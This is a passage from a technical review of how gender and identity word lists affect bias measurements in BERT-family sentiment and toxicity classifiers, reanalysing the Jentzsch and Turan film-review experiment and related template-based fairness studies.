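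Balanced training plausibly has this effect because the training set contains every review in both genders with the same rating, so the listed words don't help predict the rating. Jentzsch and Turan point out that the doubled training set might also explain differences in these results. Either way, balancing seems to have made the differences between male and female versions less one-sided but not much smaller.

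The choice of list affected the measured bias less than the choice of pretrained model, but far more than the alterations to the training reviews. Averaged over all lists and kinds of training, the absolute bias ranged from .0028 for RoBERTa base to .0095 for ALBERT large. Averaged over all models and kinds of training, it was .0032 for the pronoun list, .0057 for the WEAT-style list and .0069 for the full list.

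Jentzsch and Turan also find that, in all three pairs of models, the larger version is more biased on average. BERT large scores higher than BERT base in all nine comparisons, while ALBERT large scores higher than ALBERT base in only six. The pattern doesn't hold across different kinds of model. RoBERTa large has 355 million parameters and ALBERT large has 17 million, but RoBERTa large has about a third of ALBERT large's average bias.

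The paper describes DistilBERT's biases as about half those of BERT and RoBERTa, but its table supports this only for BERT large, which averages .0063 compared with DistilBERT's .0034. RoBERTa large also averages .0034, and RoBERTa base averages less.

Jentzsch and Turan infer that most of the bias comes from pretraining, because the training reviews had a weak effect on it and the model had a strong one. If the reviews don't contain *he* or *she*, a classifier can't learn from them that one of these words goes with better ratings. This argument has a gap, because the reviews still contain names, unlisted gender words and topics. What the classifier learns from a name such as *John* could affect how it treats *he*, since the pretrained model has already learned that they appear in similar contexts. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that their alterations don't reach all the ways gender is embedded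 in language. They propose repeating the experiment with BERT models that have already been partly debiased.

Later evidence on the source of bias is mixed. *Bias Beyond English* also found that pretrained models differ greatly in their patterns of bias. But *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that in two other tasks, one of which was identifying people's occupations from their biographies, bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of the finished classifier's bias than bias in the pretrained model did. One possible reason for the difference is that gender is closely tied to the correct answer in the occupation task, because some occupations have many more women than others. A film's rating has no such obvious link to *he* or *she*, so reviews may contain less gender bias for a classifier to learn during fine-tuning.

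### How small the differences are

All of these biases are small on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest average absolute bias, .0172, is roughly the difference between a review scoring .717 in one version and .700 in the other. DistilBERT's .0021 with the pronoun list is about a fifth of one per cent of the scale. If the classifier labels every review above .5 positive, a review scoring .60 would have to drop by .10 to be labelled negative, which is nearly six times the highest average bias.

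Individual reviews can change by more than the average. Jentzsch and Turan mention a standard deviation, which would show how widely the differences vary, but their tables don't include it. They also don't report how many reviews changed from positive to negative, which is the kind of failure *BiasFinder* counts. Even a tiny average difference could reorder films with close scores in a system that ranks thousands of them, but the experiment didn't test such a system.

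The classifiers were also less accurate than they should have been. Jentzsch and Turan report accuracies between 77 and 84 per cent, which they call comparable to baseline values. Four ALBERT classifiers fall below that range even after rounding, and other researchers get much better results from the same models and the same collection of reviews. *LlamBERT* (2024) reports 91.2 per cent for DistilBERT, 92.4 for BERT base and 94.3 for BERT large. The unaltered classifiers here scored 81.2, 81.8 and 80.5, so they made two to three and a half times as many mistakes. *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification* (2020) reports 89.5 per cent for logistic regression, a far simpler method, applied to word frequencies.

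This limits what we can conclude from the scores about film-review classifiers in general. Jentzsch and Turan found that less accurate classifiers tended to have higher absolute bias (a correlation of −.48). The ALBERT models, which have low accuracy and high bias, probably account for much of this correlation, but better-trained classifiers might still show smaller differences. The comparison between lists is less affected, because an unaltered classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on which list the tester uses.

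Fine-tuning also involves chance, for example in the order of the reviews, so training the same classifier again could change its scores by an unknown amount. Jentzsch and Turan retrained classifiers for 21 conditions with different batch sizes (the number of reviews a model processes before each adjustment) and saw no sign that bias differed, but they don't give the scores. Small differences between two classifiers, such as .0024 and .0025, therefore mean little. Again, this affects comparisons between classifiers more than comparisons between lists on a single classifier.

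### Follow-ups

No published study appears to have replicated the comparison between the three lists. The paper reports results only for film reviews. *bias-bert* can also handle tweets, and results for them would be a useful check on a different kind of text. Jentzsch and Turan planned to extend the experiment to other applications.

The closest later work tests individual word pairs. Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, gave five ready-made sentiment tools short sentences such as "My aunt is in an earthquake" and changed only the family word. Two of the tools rated every sentence as neutral. The others reacted differently to different pairs, as these results from Microsoft Azure's tool show:

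| Female and male word | Probability of negative sentiment, female | Probability of negative sentiment, male |
|---|---|---|
| *Aunt* and *uncle* | .85 | .67 |
| *Sister* and *brother* | .81 | .76 |
| *Mother* and *father* | .87 | .88 |
| *Niece* and *nephew* | .76 | .83 |

A tester who used only *aunt* and *uncle* would conclude that the tool rates sentences about women more negatively, and one who used only *niece* and *nephew* would conclude the reverse. Yeganegi and colleagues didn't compare lists, and these figures come from a single sentence pattern about an earthquake. But the figures show that word pairs that are about equally reasonable choices for representing gender can shift a measurement in opposite directions, as a reversal like BERT large's requires. The differences, up to .18, are also far larger than in the film reviews, probably because one word makes up much more of a six-word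 sentence than of a full review.

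## Why a longer list gives a larger score

The full list gave a higher absolute bias than the pronoun list in all 21 combinations of model and training, and Jentzsch and Turan interpret this as a sign that most of the listed terms carry bias. But a longer list also alters more reviews, replaces more words in each, and includes swaps that change more than gender. Any of these can raise the score of a classifier that has no preference between men and women. The published tables give a fairly exact figure for the effect of altering more reviews and allow rough tests of the other explanations.

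### More reviews altered

A list's coverage is the share of reviews that contain at least one of its words. Coverage affects any average over all 25,000 reviews, because reviews with none of these words add only zeros.

Jentzsch and Turan don't report coverage, but we can work it out from the number of reviews whose score stayed the same. This requires treating the appendix's headings "N=0" and "N > 0" as swapped, as in the counts for BERT large and ALBERT base above. The counts support this. Coverage depends on the list and the reviews, so the number of unchanged reviews should be nearly the same for every classifier. In the column headed "N > 0", the seven unaltered classifiers have between 8,693 and 8,805 reviews with the pronoun list, and between 4,239 and 4,311 with the full list. In the column headed "N=0", the pronoun-list counts range from 6,020 to 14,075. If the headings were correct,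 seven different models would have scored the male version higher for almost the same number of reviews, which would be a strange coincidence.

DistilBERT's averages with the full list support the same conclusion. Its absolute bias averages .0047 over the changed reviews and .0039 over all reviews, which is consistent with 4,242 reviews being unchanged. If 12,941 were unchanged, as the printed heading indicates, the average over all reviews would be about .0023.

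With the columns corrected, the score changed in about 65 per cent of reviews with the pronoun list, 73 per cent with the WEAT-style list and 83 per cent with the full list. Coverage must be at least this high, because a review with no listed words can't change. It could be higher if some swaps left the score the same, but the close agreement between the seven models suggests that this was rare. Such swaps were common after balanced training. BERT large trained on pronoun-balanced reviews has 14,811 unchanged reviews, about 6,100 more than the unaltered BERT large, so it must have given equal scores to both versions of many reviews that contain pronouns.

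The average over all reviews is the share of reviews that changed multiplied by the average change in those reviews. For DistilBERT, the growth from the pronoun list to the full list therefore splits into two factors:

$$\frac{.0039}{.0014}\approx\frac{.830}{.652}\times\frac{.0047}{.0021}\approx 1.27\times 2.24\approx 2.8$$

Coverage accounts for a factor of about 1.3 and larger changes within the altered reviews for about 2.2. The coverage factor is practically the same for all seven unaltered classifiers, but the other factor varies:

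| Pretrained model | Growth over all reviews | Growth within altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 2.79 | 2.24 |
| BERT base | 2.88 | 2.24 |
| BERT large | 3.24 | 2.65 |
| RoBERTa base | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| RoBERTa large | 2.25 | 1.83 |
| ALBERT base | 3.08 | 2.41 |
| ALBERT large | 2.55 | 2.00 |

(The published scores have only two or three significant figures, so these factors could be off by a few per cent.)

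Coverage is therefore the smaller factor for every model. It also can't directly explain why the scores grow in the paper's main table, because that table leaves out the unchanged reviews.

The split probably understates how much the changes grow in reviews that both lists alter. The 4,457 reviews that only the full list alters contain no pronouns, so they probably have fewer listed words and smaller changes. If DistilBERT's score changed by only .0021 on average in these reviews, the average change in the reviews that both lists alter would be about .0054, 2.6 times the pronoun-list score.

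### More words replaced in each review

Replacing more words can raise the absolute bias even if the classifier has no gender preference. Suppose the classifier is slightly sensitive to wording, so each swap moves the score by a small random amount. Let the movements from the *k* swaps in a review be independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*.

The variances of independent movements add up, so the total movement *D* has a variance of *ks*² and a standard deviation of *s*√*k*. A sum of several such movements roughly follows a normal distribution. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. This gives the expected absolute change:

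$$E\lvert D\rvert\approx s\sqrt{k}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=s\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi}}$$

If *s* is .001, the average absolute change is about .0016 for a review with four swaps and about .0032 for one with sixteen. The expected signed change is zero in both cases. A longer list would therefore raise this imaginary classifier's absolute bias, while its total bias would stay near zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove a related result about comparing a model's accuracy across social groups in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. When the accuracy figures are noisy, the average size of the groups' deviations from the mean comes out too high, because positive and negative errors cannot cancel once the signs are dropped. After Lum and colleagues corrected for this in a real dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

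Their noise comes from groups with few people in them. The film-review classifiers don't have that problem, and they evidently give the same text the same score every time, since thousands of reviews with identical versions show a difference of exactly zero. But unpredictable shifts in score when the wording changes inflate the average absolute difference in the same way.

Language models react more when more words change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used a language model to paraphrase 100 medical cases, changing between 5 and 60 per cent of the text while keeping the meaning. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, yes-or-no questions about each case. As more of the text changed, the share of answers that flipped rose from 6 to 14 per cent for a question about managing the problem at home, and from 5 to 13 per cent for one about visiting a clinic.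 On a third question the share hardly changed, because the model gave nearly every case the same answer.

The formula predicts less growth in the film-review scores than was observed. The word counts in the tutorial *Sentiment analysis with TFLearn* suggest about four pronouns per review and between six and seven words from the full list. Dividing by coverage gives about six swaps per altered review with the pronoun list and eight with the full list. The formula then predicts that the average change would grow by a factor of √(8/6), or about 1.15. The counts in the appendix, which probably include tweets, raise the predicted factor to about 1.2. The observed factors range from 1.5 to 2.65.

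The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a review that uses *he* ten times has the same swap ten times, and each may have a similar effect on the classifier's score. In the extreme case, every swap in a review moves the score by the same amount in the same direction, so the total change is proportional to the number of swaps. The factor would still be only 1.3, or 1.5 with the appendix's counts, which is enough to explain the larger score for RoBERTa base but not for the other six models.

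The words that the full list adds must therefore have a larger effect per swap than the pronouns do. In the random model, their swaps would need roughly two and a half times the spread of pronoun swaps to produce DistilBERT's scores. This is a rough calculation from average counts, but the gap is too wide for the number of swaps alone to explain.

### Swaps that change more than gender

One reason for the larger effect could be that swapping a noun often changes more than gender. The words *god*, *guy*, *guys*, *actor* and *actors* have awkward partners, such as *goddess* and *gal*. By the appendix's counts, these five words make up about 18 per cent of the swaps that the full list adds to the pronoun list. Apart from the trouble with *her*, pronoun swaps have fewer side effects, because *he* and *she* are very common words with little meaning beyond gender.

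Testers could avoid some rare partners by pairing words of similar frequency. Hall Maudslay and colleagues did this with first names when they balanced training text, pairing the 2,500 most frequent male names with the 2,500 most frequent female names so that partners were similar in frequency and in how strongly each was associated with its gender. Nouns offer much less choice, since a word like *guy* has only a few possible female partners and none of them is as common.

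How far a score moves can depend heavily on the kind of word replaced. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested a version of ColBERTv2, a search program that scores how well a document answers a query. The documents were short professional profiles, and each edit replaced a single item. Changing "ten" to another number word moved the score by about 1.5 per cent on average. Replacing a first name with one associated with another race moved it by 11.4 per cent, and replacing *Emily* with an invented name such as *Zephyrox* moved it by 13.7 per cent. The invented names had the largest effect even though they don't represent a gender or any other group. A film-review classifier could likewise react to *goddess* or *gal* partly because the words are uncommon.

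These side effects may not cancel out in the total bias. *God* becomes *goddess* only in the female version, so if a phrase such as "oh my goddess" lowers the score, the classifier appears to prefer men. The mistakes with *her* occur only in the male version and could shift the total bias in the opposite direction. The signed average reduces the effect of random reactions to wording, but not of errors that always occur in the same version.

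### Do the added words carry gender bias?

Some of the growth may still be real gender bias. A classifier could score *he* and *she* almost alike but have learned to associate *mom* with praise and *dad* with complaint, which a list of only pronouns wouldn't detect. The sentiment tools that Yeganegi and colleagues tested gave quite different results for different pairs of family words, so nouns plausibly carry associations that pronouns don't.

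The total bias gives some support to Jentzsch and Turan. If DistilBERT's reactions to the pronoun list were independent random movements, their average over 16,301 altered reviews would typically be within about .00002 of zero. The published total bias is .0009, more than forty times as large, so the classifier reacts to these words systematically. The average absolute total bias is also larger for longer lists. Across the seven unaltered classifiers, it is .0024 with the pronoun list, .0032 with the WEAT-style list and .0038 with the full list.

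But the total bias grows more slowly than the absolute bias. DistilBERT's total bias is 43 per cent of its absolute bias with the pronoun list and 34 per cent with the full list. This share falls in six of the seven unaltered classifiers, all except BERT base, and it falls most in BERT large, from 52 to 11 per cent. If the added words mostly showed the same preference as the pronouns, only more strongly, the share should have stayed level or risen.

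The classifiers with balanced training make the point more sharply:

| Classifier with balanced training | Absolute bias, pronoun list | Absolute bias, full list | Total bias, pronoun list | Total bias, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | .0022 | .0052 | −.0012 | −.0003 |
| BERT base | .0023 | .0055 | −.0000 | +.0005 |

In both rows the absolute bias more than doubles, although there is almost no overall preference for either gender with the full list. The comparison is imperfect because the two lists were also used with different training reviews. Still, the absolute bias can evidently grow a lot without a matching increase in the total bias.

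The extra changes may still reflect gender bias. The classifier might favour women in some kinds of review and men in others, as Jentzsch and Turan suspect, and those biases would also cancel in the total. The absolute bias can't distinguish them from a general sensitivity to wording, because both produce differences of mixed sign, so its growth doesn't establish that the added words carry gender bias.

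Another problem with the claim that *most* of the words carry bias is that the scores contain almost no information about the majority of the list, because a few dozen words produce nearly all the swaps. The scores also don't grow in proportion to the number of terms. Averaged over all models and kinds of training, about two-thirds of the growth comes with the step from the pronoun list to the WEAT-style list, which adds only a dozen or so pairs. The other 324 pairs add the remaining third.

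### Swaps that keep gender fixed

A control experiment could settle much of this. Alongside each swap from male to female, the tester would make a comparable swap within one gender, such as *guy* to *man* or *mom* to *mother*. These changes alter the wording and leave the gender alone, so they show how much the score moves for other reasons. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two averages:

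$$\text{excess}=\operatorname{mean}\lvert\text{change when gender changes}\rvert-\operatorname{mean}\lvert\text{change when gender stays the same}\rvert$$

If the excess grew from the pronoun list to the full list, that would support Jentzsch and Turan's reading. If the same-gender changes grew just as fast, the longer list would mainly be adding sensitivity to wording.

The control swaps have to resemble the gender swaps in other respects, such as how common the words are and how many are replaced. Replacing *guy* with *man* swaps one common word for another, so it is too mild a comparison for replacing *guy* with *gal*. Replacing *guy* with *fella* or *bloke* would be a fairer comparison, because both are about as rare as *gal* in the appendix's counts. Pronouns are harder to control for because English has no second word for *he*, but a tester could replace *he* with several male names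 and several female names, then compare the variation within each gender with the difference between the genders.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) used a similar design in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources, replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures, and scored the results using a sentiment classifier with a scale from −1 to +1. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same comment averaged .36 to .42, depending on the source.

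They didn't compare variation within a gender to variation between genders, but one of their examples shows why that comparison matters. The classifier gave "I hate Katy Perry" a score of −.10, "I hate Taylor Swift" −.40 and "I hate Rihanna" −.60. "I hate Justin Timberlake" got −.30, which is between the scores for Perry and Swift. A tester who paired Timberlake with Perry would find that the male version scores lower, while one who paired him with Rihanna would find that it scores higher.

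In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) ran a full same-gender control on BERT-family models. They tested coreference resolution on passages from novels, each containing two men and two women. In the control version, the two men exchanged names and so did the two women. In the gender-swapped versions, the men and women exchanged names and the other gendered words changed too. For each kind of swap, Xie and colleagues measured how often a model was right about one version and wrong about the other. They used the difference between the two rates as the measure of gender bias.

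Two studies from 2026 made similar comparisons with large language models answering medical questions. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked models to rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases. In one condition they changed only the patient's stated gender, and in another they changed only the first name, keeping its gender and race. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam questions and, separately, paraphrased one sentence of each. All three studies found that outputs often changed when gender did not:

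| Test and model | Outputs that changed with gender | Outputs that changed with gender fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, BERT base | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Xie and colleagues, BERT large | 12.6% | 10.3% |
| Xie and colleagues, SpanBERT base | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| Xie and colleagues, SpanBERT large | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Young and Matthews, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Young and Matthews, Gemini-3-Flash | 19.2% | 18.5% |
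| Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 14.9% | 14.1% |

The control rate is at least three-quarters of the gender rate in every row. Kong found a similar result in the search program, where swaps between a male and a female name changed the score only 1.21 times as much as swaps between two names of the same gender.

The excess was statistically significant in all four of Xie and colleagues' models, so gender did matter there. The measured excess may be slightly too high, because the gender-swapped passages also had new pronouns and nouns, while the control passages had only new names. None of these studies tested film reviews or compared lists of different lengths, so we can't use them to work out how much of the film-review scores is due to gender. They do show that the same-gender part can make up most of a raw score.

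Running the same text twice is a weaker control because it measures only the randomness in a model's output, which the film-review classifiers don't have. Gemini-3-Flash changed 0.4 per cent of its urgency ratings when Young and Matthews repeated the same cases, compared with 18.5 per cent when they replaced the name with another of the same gender. In another of their experiments, Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed about as many words.

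Repeated runs are still useful as a minimum standard for models whose answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that if answers change less often when a patient's race or sex is changed than when the same prompt is repeated, the change in race or sex can't explain that rate. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) makes this comparison for résumé summaries and finds that changing the name alters the wording slightly more than repeating the prompt does.

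A baseline can also make bias look larger. *FairPair* (2024) compares the texts that language models write about John and Jane, and divides the difference by the models' normal variation. The larger models had smaller raw differences, but they also varied less, so their scaled bias was higher. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) still found effects of race after a control in which the neutral word "standing" replaced "White" or "Black". Averaged over five models, adding "Black" changed an accuracy measure by .102, compared with −.008 for "standing".

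However, subtracting the control's average absolute change from that of the gender swaps can hide a real preference. Suppose that wording alone changes a classifier's scores with a standard deviation of .003, and that gender adds a constant .001 in favour of men. The average absolute change is then about .0025 for gender swaps and .0024 for same-gender swaps. The difference is little more than .0001, whereas the signed average for gender swaps would be the full .001. A good control experiment would therefore include both the signed and absolute averages for both kinds of swap.

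DeepSeek-V3.1 changed about the same number of urgency ratings when only the gender changed as when the name changed to another of the same gender. But when only the gender changed, it rated the female version less urgent 1.57 times as often as the male version. The corresponding ratio for same-gender name swaps was 1.02. Gemini-3-Flash changed more ratings than DeepSeek-V3.1 when only the gender changed, but equally often in both directions. It rated women less urgent more often than men only when name and gender changed together, by a ratio of 1.34.

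Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Qwen3-32B, another language model, whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the gender in a biography changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the gender to female consistently lowered the model's log-odds for "professor" (the logarithm of the odds it gives that answer) by about 0.5. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

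## Word choice in other classifier tests, from sentence templates to large language models

The full list gave higher scores in the film-review experiment partly because it altered more reviews, and more words in each. Tests built from sentence templates rule out both causes. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "___ feels angry", which the tester fills with an expression for a woman and then with one for a man. However long the list is, every test sentence contains a gender word, and the two versions usually differ only in the gap. If the result still depends on the list, the particular words on it must be the cause.

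### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 such sentences. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists it among the earliest datasets made to detect race and gender bias in language software, and notes that researchers often use it to test sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

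The corpus has eleven templates, each with a gap for a person. Kiritchenko and Mohammad filled the gap with 60 expressions. Forty are first names, half female and half male, from lists of African American and European American names that Caliskan and colleagues used. The other 20 form ten pairs: *she* and *he*, *this woman* and *this man*, *this girl* and *this boy*, and seven pairs of relatives or partners, such as *my aunt* and *my uncle*. These ten pairs are much like the WEAT-style list in the film-review experiment.

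Seven of the templates have a second gap for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was ___". Twenty words can fill this gap, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, which makes 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences. The other four templates, such as "I saw ___ in the market", have no emotion word and add 4 × 60 = 240 sentences.

Fifty teams ran their systems on these sentences as part of a 2018 competition, without knowing what the sentences were for. They submitted 219 systems, all trained on tweets. Each system rated one quality of a text from 0 to 1, either the strength of one emotion or the valence, meaning how positive the text is. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then tested whether each system's average score differed between female and male sentences:

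| Quality rated | Systems | No significant difference | Higher for female sentences | Higher for male sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 |
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 |

About three-quarters of the systems favoured one gender. On valence, the closest of the five qualities to film-review sentiment, most systems scored female sentences higher, whereas most of the film-review classifiers favoured male versions. The systems, training texts and test sentences all differed, so the gender words are only one possible reason for the difference.

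In the systems with a significant preference, the average score difference between female and male sentences was no larger than .03. Single pairs differed by up to .34, and the differences within one system covered a range of up to .57. If .34 is the largest difference in either direction, a system with a range of .57 must have scored the female sentence at least .23 higher in one pair and at least .23 lower in another. The pairs vary in template, emotion word and gender words, so any of the three could have changed the direction.

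Gender words also changed the scores of the systems without a significant preference. On the four emotion tasks, their differences were usually about twice as large as those of the other systems, but the female sentence scored higher in some pairs and lower in others. For anger, the average difference was .042 in the pairs where the female sentence scored higher and .043 in the pairs where it scored lower. This is the same pattern as a low total bias with a high absolute bias. Most of these systems had also done poorly on the competition's ordinary tweets.

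Kiritchenko and Mohammad don't report results for names and noun phrases separately, so readers can't tell whether the two produce different bias measurements. For each combination of template and emotion word, they made eleven comparisons: one for each of the ten noun-phrase pairs, and one between the average scores for the 20 female names and the 20 male names. Names appear in two-thirds of the sentences but account for only one of the eleven comparisons. A system could therefore favour women in sentences with names and still appear to favour men overall.

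Averaging the names also hides any differences between them. The race test compares only averaged names, and no system's differences spanned more than .15. Some of the contrast with .57 in the gender test may come from this averaging rather than from the systems being less sensitive to race.

### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier estimates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Bias tests for these classifiers use lists of identity words, such as *gay*, *Muslim* and *black*, just as sentiment tests use lists of gender words.

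Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, wrote a list of 51 identity terms by hand. It includes *male* and *female*, but most of its terms concern religion, ethnicity, nationality, age, disability or sexual orientation. They trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. *Gay* appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

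To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages were almost all harmless and contained the identity terms with the most lopsided use. The team then tested the classifier on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___".

A false positive is a harmless sentence that the classifier calls toxic. If FPR is the rate of false positives over all the test sentences and FPR*ₜ* the rate for sentences with the term *t*, the bias measure is

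$$\sum_{t}\lvert \mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t\rvert$$

The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the added passages, but was 77.72 with the same number of randomly chosen passages. The sum for one classifier can't exceed 51, because there are 51 terms and rates lie between 0 and 1, so the published figures probably add up the ten copies of each classifier that Dixon and colleagues trained. If so, the average gap per term fell from about .15 to a little over .10.

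Dixon and colleagues used the same list to choose the extra passages and to measure the improvement, so their result can't show whether the classifier also became fairer to groups whose names weren't on the list. They hoped that later methods would not need people to pick the terms.

### Words held out of the list

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 47 single words from Dixon and colleagues' list into two groups. They used 35 to correct a toxicity classifier and held out the other 12 for testing. To measure bias, they replaced each identity word with each of the others and averaged the size of the change in score. This is a measure of absolute bias across many identities rather than two genders.

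Garg and colleagues tried three corrections:

- Blindness replaces all 35 words with the same placeholder, so the classifier can't tell them apart.
- Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped and the toxicity label unchanged.
- Logit pairing penalizes the classifier during training whenever a swap changes its output.

With logit pairing, the classifier learns by minimizing

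$$\sum_{x}J(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}\,\lvert g(x)-g(x')\rvert$$

The first term is the ordinary error in predicting the label *y* of comment *x*. In the second, *g* is the classifier's raw output before it becomes a score between 0 and 1, and *x*′ is a randomly swapped version of *x*. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. These are the average changes in score on short, non-toxic comments from another internet forum:

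| Classifier | Swaps among the 35 words used in training | Swaps among the 12 held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | .140 | .091 |
| Blindness | .000 | .090 |
| Augmentation | .127 | .087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = .05 | .071 | .078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | .007 | .084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | .002 | .076 |

The corrections barely carried over to the held-out words. The best one removed almost 99 per cent of the measured bias for the listed words but only about a sixth for the held-out words. Blindness reduced the score for the listed words to exactly zero but left the score for the held-out words practically unchanged. Applying logit pairing only to non-toxic comments slightly raised the score for the held-out words, to .095.

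The table also shows that which classifier looks fairer depends on the word list. Logit pairing with λ = 1 scores a tenth as high as with λ = .05 on the listed words, but slightly higher on the held-out words. Blindness beats augmentation on one list and loses to it on the other. The differences on the held-out words are small and come from a single random split whose smaller part has only 12 words, so another split might rank the classifiers differently. The difference between the two columns is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

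A classifier can get a perfect score and still be biased, as one set of sentences shows. The uncorrected classifier gave "Some people are Muslim" a toxicity score of .46 and "Some people are Christian" .04. *Muslim* was among the 35 words and *Christian* among the 12. After the blindness correction, the sentences with *Muslim*, *Jewish*, *gay* and *straight* all scored .61, so swapping these words gave a difference of zero. The *Christian* sentence scored .16, so the gap between it and the *Muslim* sentence was slightly wider than before.

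Logit pairing seems to work largely by making the listed words interchangeable to the classifier. With λ = 5, the average cosine similarity between the classifier's vectors for identity words rose from .25 to .87. If a word is never part of a swap during training, logit pairing does not directly make its vector more similar to the others.

Some swaps should change the score. A classifier that scores "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" alike is making a mistake, because only the first is an insult. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected classifier had recognized and the one with λ = 5 had missed, and judged that a swap would have changed the correct label in 27 of them. They therefore focused on non-toxic comments, where such cases are rarer, but warned that sentiment tests have no equally clear dividing line.

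None of these results isolates the effect of gender words, but the problem applies to any list that a developer can train against. A tester who measures a corrected classifier with the same list used to correct it may see an improvement that hardly extends to other words. Jentzsch and Turan saw only marginal changes when they used different gender lists for training and measurement, but their balanced training had produced little improvement that a change of list could reduce.

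### Rewording the rest of the sentence

The gender words are only one of the choices in a template test. Studies that keep the gender words fixed and reword the rest of the sentence give some idea of whether changing the word list has an unusually large effect.

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the seven Equity Evaluation Corpus templates that contain emotion words, producing 40 new versions with much the same meaning. For example, they changed "The situation makes ___ feel ___" to "___ is feeling ___ due to the situation". They then fine-tuned RoBERTa base, one of the models in the film-review experiment, to classify sentiment and tested it for a gender preference on each template.

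The verdict differed from the original template's in 13 of the 40 versions. Nine versions lost a significant preference for men, three gained such a preference, and one changed from a preference for men to a preference for women. The same classifier can therefore pass or fail a gender test with the same gender words, depending on the rest of the sentence.

Seshadri and colleagues also reworded templates for three other tasks. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "A man bought a bagel", so the right answer is neutral. In masked-word prediction, the model fills in a missing word. For the third task, toxicity detection, they measured bias with the sum used by Dixon and colleagues and its counterpart for toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

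| Task and measure | Original templates | Average after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, female minus male probability of "neutral" | −.037 | .007 |
| Inference, female minus male share of neutral answers | −.114 | .028 |
| Masked words, positive traits linked more to men | 21.7% | 52.5% |
| Masked words, negative traits linked more to men | 21.1% | 55.3% |
| Toxicity, differences in false positives | 7.69 | 5.78 |
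| Toxicity, differences in missed toxic sentences | 1.22 | 2.77 |

Seshadri and colleagues summarize these results as changes ranging from an 81 per cent fall to a 162 per cent rise. The fall is in the first row and the rise in the fourth, so neither figure concerns sentiment. The fall also starts from a very small difference, so it is small in absolute terms.

Single rewordings had a more striking effect on the masked-word result. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share of negative traits linked more to men from 21 to 71 per cent, while changing it to "can be described as" lowered the share to under 3 per cent.

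In the film-review experiment, the full list raised the absolute bias by 50 to about 170 per cent over the pronoun list. Changing the list and rewording the sentences therefore have effects of broadly similar size. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and measures differ and a template sentence is far shorter than a review. Still, it gives no reason to think that the gender list is the only choice that can change a bias test's result, or that its effect is minor.

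Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, asked whether such changes also alter the ranking of models. They rebuilt two tests of whether models link occupations to genders. One was Winogender, in which a model decides whom a pronoun refers to. The score is the share of sentence pairs in which the answer changes with the pronoun's gender. On the original sentences, a large question-answering model scored 15.4 per cent and its medium-sized version 16.7. When they added an irrelevant clause after the occupation, such as "who just returned from the beach", the large model's score rose to 23.5 per cent and the medium-sized model's fell to 14.8. The large model thus went from slightly less biased than the medium-sized one to clearly more biased.

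The other test, BiasNLI, consists of about two million inference pairs like the one about the doctor and the bagel. The score is the share of neutral answers, and a higher share means less bias. When Selvam and colleagues made the sentences negative ("did not buy"), the score of an older model, ELMo-DA, fell from 41.6 to 13.4 per cent while that of a RoBERTa model rose from 15.3 to 20.0, which reversed their ranking. Selvam and colleagues call the change in ELMo-DA a reduction in bias, but by their own definition fewer neutral answers mean more bias.

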